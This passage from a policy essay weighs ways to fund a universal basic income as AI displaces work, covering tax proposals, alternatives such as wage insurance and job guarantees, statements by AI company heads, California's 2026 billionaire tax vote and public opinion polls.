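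A consumption tax also fails if the owners of AI consume almost nothing and reinvest nearly all their profits in more data centres. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly, although taxing more now means less growth later. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. With faster growth and different assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, it is 11%. The model offers little guidance for near-term budgets because it assumes that an AI system already owns all the capital in the economy.

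Growiec and colleagues favour taxing capital more strongly than Korinek and Lockwood do. They argue that once AI can do every task, software will be abundant but the hardware it runs on will be scarce, so nearly all income will go to the owners of chips and robots. The two groups disagree partly because Korinek and Lockwood look for taxes that do little damage to investment, while Growiec and colleagues ask which policies would reduce inequality and deliberately leave people's saving decisions out of their framework. They concede that owners could move their capital abroad unless countries cooperated, and would lobby to stop the UBI from growing as fast as profits.

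In theory, the best thing to tax is economic rent, meaning any return beyond what was needed to get someone to invest. Taxing land, for example, doesn't reduce its supply. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so even a 100% tax on that income could not fund a UBI that costs nearly 14% of GDP. Monopoly profits from AI may turn out to be much larger, but a huge profit can also be a fair reward for a risky investment, and a tax office can't easily tell the difference afterwards.

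Several recent proposals would tax the use of AI, for example by charging for each token, the small unit of text that language models process. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumers' use, because taxing businesses for using productive tools makes everything they produce more expensive. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax might help for a while but would eventually raise very little, as software's share of income shrank. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's objection that the tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive and require a system for monitoring what people do with AI. The paper also models countries whose AI belongs to foreign companies. In these simulations, if AI takes over whole jobs, the surplus that goes to its owners roughly doubles to a quarter of output, and foreigners end up with at least 70% of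 the capital. Such a country might find it very hard to fund a UBI from AI profits.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, want to tax automation for a different reason. Suppose seven firms compete, a worker earns $100 a day, and AI can do the same job for $30. A laid-off worker replaces $30 of the lost wage from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on these firms' products. The layoff saves the employer $70 and costs the seven firms $35 in sales, but the employer loses only $5 of those sales. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best even for the firms' owners as a group.

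In this model, a UBI doesn't reduce the incentive to automate, because people receive the same amount whether or not they lose their jobs. A tax on profits doesn't reduce it either, but severance pay does, because it makes each layoff more expensive for the employer. Wage insurance doesn't make automation less attractive to a firm, but it shrinks the $35 loss from each layoff by replacing more of the lost wage. A tax of $30 a day on the automated job would remove the distortion entirely. These results are theoretical, and in the basic version of the model the owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Officials would also have to decide what counts as an automated job, which is about as hard as deciding who has lost a job to AI.

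### The economic case for paying everyone

Unlike many benefits, a UBI doesn't shrink when the recipient takes a job. If a benefit of $1,000 a month falls by a dollar for every dollar earned, a part-time job that pays $800 leaves the recipient no richer. With a UBI and the 17% tax, they would keep $664 of their pay. They also wouldn't have to reapply for the benefit when the job ended, and perhaps feel ashamed of doing so. Rossbach and Widerquist's scheme would reward work much less because of its 50% tax.

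The other main argument is that workers who can afford to quit can ask for more. Kasy and Lehner's brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity contrasts UBI with America's Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages. Workers lose the credit if they lose their jobs, so it makes them more dependent on their employers. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, add that if a payment leads some people to work less, employers will have to offer the rest higher wages and better conditions. They don't consider this reduction in work wasteful, since it shows that people had been doing those jobs only because they needed the money.

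There is little evidence so far that UBI strengthens workers' bargaining power. In the German trial, the payment hardly changed how large a pay cut people said they would accept before quitting, according to the same brief, and the American trial found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs. Neither trial was large enough to move wages across a whole labour market, and a permanent payment might embolden people more. But threatening to quit gives workers much less leverage when their employer already plans to replace them with software.

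### How much of a lost wage it replaces

The most obvious objection is that a UBI pays people who haven't lost work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, which meant about 7 million Americans were looking for work. They would receive only about 2% of the payments. Supporters can fairly reply that taxes would cancel the payment for most well-off people, and that the unemployment rate doesn't count graduates who have given up looking.

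For a displaced professional, the size of the payment is the bigger problem. The median full-time worker in the United States earned about $1,200 a week in 2025, or $62,400 a year. *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income* (Edwards, 2026) puts average earnings for the top tenth of workers at about $250,000. The table compares the UBI with unemployment benefits in California, which has long capped them at $450 a week.

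| Share of former pay replaced | Median worker ($62,400) | High earner ($250,000) |
|---|---|---|
| UBI of $12,000 a year | 19% | 5% |
| Unemployment benefit at the California cap | 38% | 9% |
| Both | 57% | 14% |

California normally pays these benefits for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. Someone out of work for more than a year would therefore get more from the UBI, and a translator whose occupation has disappeared might be out of work for much longer.

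Even 19% overstates how much the UBI would make up for a lost job. Someone who already received it while working would have come to rely on it, and the payment wouldn't rise when they lost their entire after-tax wage. The median worker's income, counting the UBI and the 17% tax but no other taxes, would drop from about $63,700 to the $12,000 that the UBI guarantees.

The payment could also leave some of the poorest people worse off if governments cut other programmes to fund it. Supplemental Security Income pays a disabled person with no other income up to $994 a month in 2026. If a UBI of $1,000 replaced it, someone receiving the full amount would gain $6 a month, but would be $894 a month worse off if they also lost a housing voucher worth $900. UBI doesn't by definition require such cuts, and the 17% tax would make them unnecessary, but a government that wanted a lower tax would be tempted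 to make them.

Edwards, a labour economist, calls UBI "deeply conservative and profoundly inadequate" because it accepts mass job loss as inevitable. She would rather build a better unemployment programme and improve ordinary jobs, so that losing a good one is less frightening. She points out that losing a well-paid job also means losing health insurance and a predictable income. She cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 42% of households with incomes below $25,000 said their income varied from month to month. A UBI would clearly help people with unpredictable incomes.

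### What the alternatives would cost and restore

The rough costs below assume hypothetical policy terms and exclude any savings on existing benefits. Each policy for unemployed people covers all 7 million of them.

| Policy | Yearly cost | Who gets nothing | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI of $12,000 per person | $4.1 trillion gross, perhaps $1.6 trillion net | Nobody | A fifth of the median wage |
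| Unemployment insurance at 70% of the median wage | $306 billion | Usually, people with no work record | Most of the wage, for a limited time |
| Wage insurance that covers half of a $20,000 pay cut for two years, for a million new people a year | $20 billion | Anyone who can't find a new job | Part of the old wage, on top of a new one |
| Job guarantee at $50,000 per job, including overheads | $350 billion | People who can't work | A modest wage, a routine and some recognition |
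| Public fund that pays $1,000 per person | None once the fund holds $8.6 trillion | Nobody | A small share of company profits |

Stronger unemployment insurance seems by far the best value at 4% unemployment, because the money goes to people who have just lost a wage. Korinek and Juelfs agree that targeted benefits currently do more for people in need than a UBI would. This advantage shrinks as unemployment rises. At 20% unemployment, the insurance in the table would cost about $1.5 trillion, nearly as much as the UBI's current net cost. The UBI's net cost would also rise, because fewer people would earn enough to be net payers.

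When people take a new job at lower pay, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. The United States has offered it on a small scale to older workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied that programme in 2024 by comparing workers above and below the eligibility age of 50. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the extra tax they paid covered the cost. Of all these policies, wage insurance may do the most for people's standing per dollar because it gets them back into ordinary jobs, but it doesn't help people whom no employer will hire.

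The job guarantee is the only policy in the table that provides work directly. The Austrian trial suggests that a guaranteed job can restore some recognition and financial security, but a $50,000 job would still be a steep drop for someone who used to earn $250,000.

A public fund would give people a share of the profits from AI, rather than relying on later taxes on those profits. Korinek and Juelfs note that 47% of American families owned no shares in 2019, even indirectly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to build such a fund by having AI companies pay a tax in shares. Korinek and Lockwood favour this kind of policy because it works as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little but people keep their jobs, and if AI takes over most work, the fund should grow quickly. Growiec and colleagues also favour it, but warn that ownership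 would soon become concentrated again if people could sell their stakes.

The main obstacle to paying a universal income from an investment fund is the size of the fund required. At a return of 4%, paying everyone in the United States $12,000 a year would take $300,000 per person, or about $103 trillion, more than three times American GDP. Norway has a fund of about that size per citizen, but built it from decades of oil revenue. Dividends and share prices also tend to fall in recessions, when Goldman Sachs expects most AI layoffs to come, so a fund would need reserves to keep its payments steady.

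Korinek and Juelfs suggest starting with a small UBI now and tying it to the part of national income that does not go to workers. If that part is 40% of a $30 trillion economy, 3% of it would pay each person about $1,050 a year. If automation doubled the economy and raised that part to 80%, the same 3% would pay about $4,200. The payment would grow faster than the economy as wages became less important, and Congress would not have to vote for each increase. The payment would still be small by then, and Congress could change the formula.

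### When work itself deserves a subsidy

Korinek and Juelfs also ask whether a government should pay people to do work that the economy no longer needs. In their model, a planner who cares equally about everyone's welfare gives everyone the same income. As machines improve, the planner lets people stop working, starting with those who produce the least and enjoy their jobs the least. Current welfare rules often put the most pressure to find work on the least productive people instead.

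The model also gives a formula for how much money would make up for a lost job, though for some people no sum would be enough. The amount is roughly the wage, minus the value of the free time gained, plus the value of whatever else the job provided. Someone who earned $200 a day, values the extra free time at $80 and got nothing else from the job would need $120 a day. If the job's companionship and sense of purpose were worth $150 a day to them, they would need $270.

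Korinek and Juelfs think most employees would need less than their wage to make up for losing their jobs, and cite a Gallup poll in which about 65% of Americans were not engaged in their work. That seems too optimistic, because a bored employee may still depend on the job for status, and the formula has no term for the shame of being out of work while the neighbours have jobs.

They conclude that subsidising work makes sense in only two cases: when a person's work benefits others in ways that the wage doesn't reflect, or when people underestimate what work does for them. Suppose a job pays $6 an hour and the worker values free time at $12 an hour. The job's routine and companionship are worth another $6 an hour to the worker, who thinks they are worth only $3, and the neighbours gain $2 from living in a more sociable town. The worker stays at home because the job seems to be worth only $9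 an hour, although its full value is $14. The right subsidy is $5 an hour, the $3 that the worker overlooks plus the neighbours' $2.

The evidence on whether people underestimate the value of work is mixed. Most of the refugees in the Bangladesh trial offered to work for nothing, so they evidently knew what the job did for them and had lacked only a job offer. However, the Austrian men who chose early retirement and died sooner probably didn't expect it to harm them. Work can also make other people worse off. Commuters add to traffic, and people who work long hours to get ahead can make others feel left behind.

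Because people disagree about this, Korinek and Juelfs would attach no work conditions to a basic income. They expect societies to develop other sources of structure and company in time, as many have for retired people, but think people raised to value hard work may take a generation to accept life without it. In the meantime, they say, governments may do well to support jobs for people who want them.

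## Statements, polls and laws since 2025

Economists can suggest ways to fund a UBI, but adopting one takes a vote. Since 2025, several of the people who would pay the most have said that governments should support the incomes of displaced workers. In this section, "elites" means the heads and main shareholders of technology companies, and the officeholders who decide on taxes and benefits. So far, they have voiced much more support than they have funded or written into law.

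### What the heads of AI companies have proposed

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said the most about who should pay. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments first track job losses better and try to slow them, for example with wage insurance, training grants and tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour anyway, Amodei thinks much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. This could be a UBI funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. The essay gives no amount or tax rate.

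Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, follows a similar order. It prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance in a less severe scenario and turns to basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. This order is sensible on cost grounds while few people are out of work. It also means Anthropic is not calling for UBI legislation now.

Amodei agrees that money would not be enough. In his essay, he calls meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than income, but says policy can't address them directly and can only give society time to work them out. This seems to understate what policy can do, since the job guarantee in Marienthal appears to have improved people's sense of recognition.

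Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *The Atlantic* on 30 April 2026 that he believed in UBI less strongly than he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He said fixed payments could still be useful, but that people need to share in the gains as AI shifts the balance from labour to capital. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, mentions two ways to do this, a public wealth fund and "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing power to use or sell. A laid-off bookkeeper would presumably sell their share, so their income from it would depend on a market price that nobody guarantees.

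Altman's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, was more precise about who should pay. It proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and that landowners pay 2.5% of the value of their land. Such a tax would fall on companies like OpenAI.

In April 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that a "universal HIGH INCOME", sent as cheques by the federal government, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The post, which Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces, doesn't specify an amount or a tax to fund it. Musk argued that the cheques wouldn't cause inflation because machines would increase output by far more than the money supply grew.

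This isn't true yet, even if it eventually will be. If the government created $4.1 trillion this year to pay everyone $1,000 a month, and people spent it all, spending in a $30 trillion economy would rise by about 14%. If output grew by 3%, prices would rise by roughly 10%. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist (2026), a UBI supporter, calls the forecast possible but "wishful thinking".

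In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in January, Musk also warned that a high universal income could come with social unrest, because people would get what they wanted and find that their job didn't matter.

None of the three has committed money on the scale of these proposals. Anthropic announced an initial $200 million in June, but it was for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to Fortune (2026). Altman helped start the OpenResearch trial, which paid participants about $40 million over three years. Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump in 2024, and then led the new administration's drive to cut federal spending. He had other reasons to support Trump, whose administration doesn't want a UBI.

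### California's vote on taxing billionaires

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. About 200 people would have paid it. The measure reserved 90% of the revenue for health care and most of the rest for education and food assistance (Backus 2026, *California Prop 40 results*). A tax of this kind could help to fund a UBI, although the measure did not propose one. The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. Shared equally, that would have been a single payment of about $2,500 per Californian.

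Voters rejected California's wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Its opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as its supporters. That is nearly four-fifths of what all 122 American guaranteed income pilots paid out between 2017 and 2025. The largest donor was Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who gave $102 million to the main opposition group. Most of the $333.1 million the group raised came from billionaires (ABC News, 2026, *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects*).

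If the tax would have cost billionaires $100 billion, spending $378 million to oppose it made sense for them as a group even if the campaign lowered the chance of the tax passing by only half a percentage point. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise less, in the tens of billions of dollars. At $30 billion, the campaign would have had to lower the chance by about 1.3 points to be worth its cost. Individual donors also had good reason to contribute, since someone with $200 billion would have owed $10 billion, about a hundred times what Brin gave.

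Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires who opposed the tax also put a rival measure, Proposition 42, on the same ballot. It passed, leading by 2.6 points with 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). It amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on personal property, including shares, business stakes and intellectual property. Wallace (2026), in *Sergey Brin's $102 million helped sink California's billionaire tax*, reports that critics say the ban could even cover capital gains taxes, which are one of Amodei's two ways to fund a UBI. Congress could still impose such taxes nationally, but California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, now has less power to tax the wealth they create than it had before the union tried to tax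 billionaires.

This is roughly what the historical objection predicts, but money doesn't explain all of it. The same committee also paid for a third measure, Proposition 41, which would have made it harder to raise some new taxes, but it failed. Several groups that usually want more public spending, including the California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood, also opposed the billionaire tax. They argued that a one-time tax wouldn't solve a lasting budget problem. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, warned that billionaires would leave.

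Some did leave, or at least changed their address. Brin now lists one in Nevada. Their departure would probably cost the state less than it would have gained, since the Legislative Analyst's Office put the loss of income tax at under $1 billion a year. Still, people can move away, which makes it harder for a single state to fund a basic income. This is less of a problem for a national government, because American citizens owe federal income tax wherever they live.

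Newsom has proposed a national tax on loans that billionaires take out against their assets. Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the state's labour federation, said that many opponents "insist they're for taxing billionaires more, just not this way", and invited them to work on other proposals. The union plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't act.

Not all technology billionaires oppose the tax. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2026 that he was perfectly fine with it. Brin's donations show how much opposition a tax on AI wealth would face from others in the industry, even if Amodei, Altman and Musk all supported it, but they don't show that any of the three is insincere.

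### What governments have said and enacted

In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, told the *Financial Times* that the country might need some sort of UBI, along with lifelong retraining, to soften the decline of industries that AI replaced. He said people in government were talking about UBI, but it was not government policy.

In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has acknowledged that AI could change work fundamentally and that basic income deserves serious consideration, according to Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster DW. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, went further and suggested that an unconditional basic income could cushion the disruption. He was still considering the idea in October, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). Both men belong to the conservative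 CDU, which makes their interest more surprising than it would be from politicians on the left. They are considering basic income even though the head of the federal employment agency doesn't expect mass unemployment, but rather that AI will eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and that a similar number of new ones will appear.

Merz's cabinet has moved in the opposite direction in its bills. In December 2025 it approved a reform of the basic benefit for unemployed people that lets job centres stop all payments to those who repeatedly miss appointments or refuse work. If Finnish recipients felt better partly because nobody was checking on them, the reform is likely to make being unemployed worse for Germans.

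In an October 2025 referendum, roughly 63% of voters in Hamburg, Germany, rejected a proposed basic income trial with about 2,000 people.

The Trump administration has been hostile to UBI. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, wrote in June 2025 that a future in which people stopped working and lived on government benefits was a fantasy of the left and would not happen. The following month Trump signed a budget law that cut health spending and will require many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. California's health workers proposed the billionaire tax largely to make up for those cuts.

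Yet Trump has also supported giving people money. The single $5,000 payment he promised in September would have no work requirement. The 2025 law also puts $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. This resembles the "universal capital accounts" that Amodei mentions as an alternative to UBI. But it can't help a 45-year-old who has just lost a job, and the children generally can't withdraw the money until they are 18.

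By the end of 2024, four American states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota) had banned their cities and counties from running guaranteed income programmes. Legislators in Arizona and Wisconsin passed similar bans, but Democratic governors vetoed them. In Texas, the attorney general sued to stop Harris County from paying about 1,900 poor households $500 a month, and the state's supreme court blocked the payments in 2024.

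The bans suggest stronger resistance than a refusal to spend would, because many of these programmes used federal or charitable money and cost the state little. Supporters of the bans said they wanted to protect the incentive to work. They may also have worried that a popular local programme would be hard to end. Researchers now have fewer places to test how a guaranteed income affects displaced workers.

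A few governments have adopted something close to a UBI, though none of them did so because of AI:

- The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, began paying each resident citizen roughly $200 a quarter in November 2025, out of a trust fund that the United States largely financed.
- South Korea is giving all residents of several rural counties 150,000 won (about $100) a month in 2026 and 2027. They receive it as vouchers for local shops, so it isn't cash, and the aim is to stop these places from emptying.
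- Ireland has made its basic income for artists permanent. It pays €325 a week, but only to about 2,000 people at a time.

Of these, only the Marshall Islands scheme fits the definition of a UBI, and it pays about $800 a year. As in Alaska, the government didn't have to raise taxes to start it.

### What people tell pollsters

Chan and colleagues cite a poll, published in December 2025 by Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Joe Biden, in which 67% of Americans said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. This suggests that the norm to work is still strong. But someone who thinks a translator needs work can still support a UBI so that the translator can pay the rent in the meantime.

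Support for UBI depends a good deal on how pollsters describe it. The clearest comparisons come from polls taken before 2025, by Pew Research Center in 2017 and 2020 and by Gallup with Northeastern University in 2017.

| Poll | American adults polled | Policy in the question | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, May 2017 | 4,135 | A guaranteed income to meet everyone's basic needs, if machines could do many human jobs | 60% |
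| Pew, May 2017 | 4,135 | A national service programme that pays people to do tasks, even if machines could do them faster or more cheaply | 58% |
| Gallup and Northeastern, September–October 2017 | 3,297 | A UBI to help people who lose their jobs because of AI | 48% |
| Pew, July–August 2020 | 11,001 | A federal UBI of about $1,000 a month for all adult citizens, whether or not they work | 45% |

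Mentioning automation in a poll question may make people more generous because it removes the suspicion that recipients are lazy, while the phrase "whether or not they work" may raise that suspicion again. The polls also differ in their dates and methods, so the wording may not explain the whole 15-point gap between the highest and lowest figures.

Taxes make a bigger difference to support. Fewer than half of UBI supporters in the Gallup poll, or roughly 22% of all adults polled, said they would pay higher taxes themselves to fund it. About 80% of supporters thought companies benefiting from AI should pay. In Finland, around the time of its trial, about 70% of people liked the idea of a basic income, but support dropped by about half when pollsters added that income taxes would have to rise.

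People asked only about the payment are likely to imagine an extra $1,000 a month. If the question also mentions a tax, they have to guess whether they would gain or lose overall, and many probably guess wrong, so changing their answer isn't necessarily selfish or inconsistent. A single person who earned $50,000 would gain about $3,400 a year from a UBI of $1,000 a month with a 17% tax, but may well say no if the pollster mentions only the tax.

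Guaranteed jobs were far more popular than a guaranteed income in Gallup's 1968 poll, but the two were about equally popular in Pew's 2017 survey. One possible reason is that Pew asked about work that machines could do better, and people may see little dignity in such a job. If so, politicians who find it easier to win support for a job guarantee than for a UBI could lose this advantage as AI improves. This is only a guess, because the two polls are half a century apart and asked about different policies.

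The California result is better evidence of what voters will do than a poll is, because the voters had heard both sides and their answer counted. The result was also closer than the spending would suggest. Swiss voters were much less supportive in November 2025, when about 78% rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs.

### How much the statements are worth

An executive gives up almost nothing by saying that governments should support displaced workers one day, and saying so may even help the business. A company that says its product will make work optional is also advertising the product, and a promise of shared wealth may calm voters who want to restrict AI.

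Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of AI executives would accept a heavy tax when the time came and the other half would fight it. If 90% of the first half and 60% of the second speak in favour of income support, then hearing an executive do so raises the chance that they would accept the tax from 50% to only 60%. Paying for a campaign to tax themselves would be much better evidence. If 30% of the first half and 2% of the second would do that, seeing an executive do it would raise the chance from 50% to 94%.

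Such actions are rare, but in December 2025 the computer billionaire Michael Dell and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion to put $250 each into the investment accounts of 25 million American children. That is more than sixteen times what opponents spent against California's billionaire tax. The Dells chose the amount and purpose of their gift. A tax would take both decisions away from the donor, which is one reason a rich person might give billions and still oppose it.

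The executives haven't broken a promise by failing to fund a UBI for people permanently out of work, because American unemployment is still low and the condition Amodei set hasn't been met. Anthropic's framework puts unemployment insurance first, so a fairer test in the next few years would be whether AI companies lobby for better insurance and offer to pay for it.

The more optimistic reading is that such open support is new. The manufacturer Robert Peel opposed even a minimum wage for the weavers. In 2026 the heads of some of the companies building the machines are discussing how to support the people the machines replace, before unemployment has risen and without any strike. There is a partial precedent, since the National Association of Manufacturers backed Nixon's plan for a guaranteed income, but that plan failed.

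Fear is still used as an argument for redistribution. In January Amodei told the world's billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of a tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026). His warning resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites concede to avoid something worse. The billionaires who opposed Proposition 40 evidently thought the risk was lower, and so far they have been right.

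Another possible motive is that companies need customers. The former labour secretary Robert Reich, whom Knight quotes, says some of the political will for redistribution may come from AI leaders who realise that people need money to buy what AI produces. But each company would share those customers with its competitors, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, so the need for customers gives AI companies a reason to support a tax that all of them must pay, but little reason to pay voluntarily.

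Even insincere statements can have consequences. A senator who proposes a tax on AI companies can now quote Amodei in its favour, and a conservative in Berlin can mention basic income without sounding like a radical. Executives who lobby against the tax would have to explain their 2026 statements. That might embarrass them, but it is weak pressure to accept a tax that collects $4.1 trillion a year.
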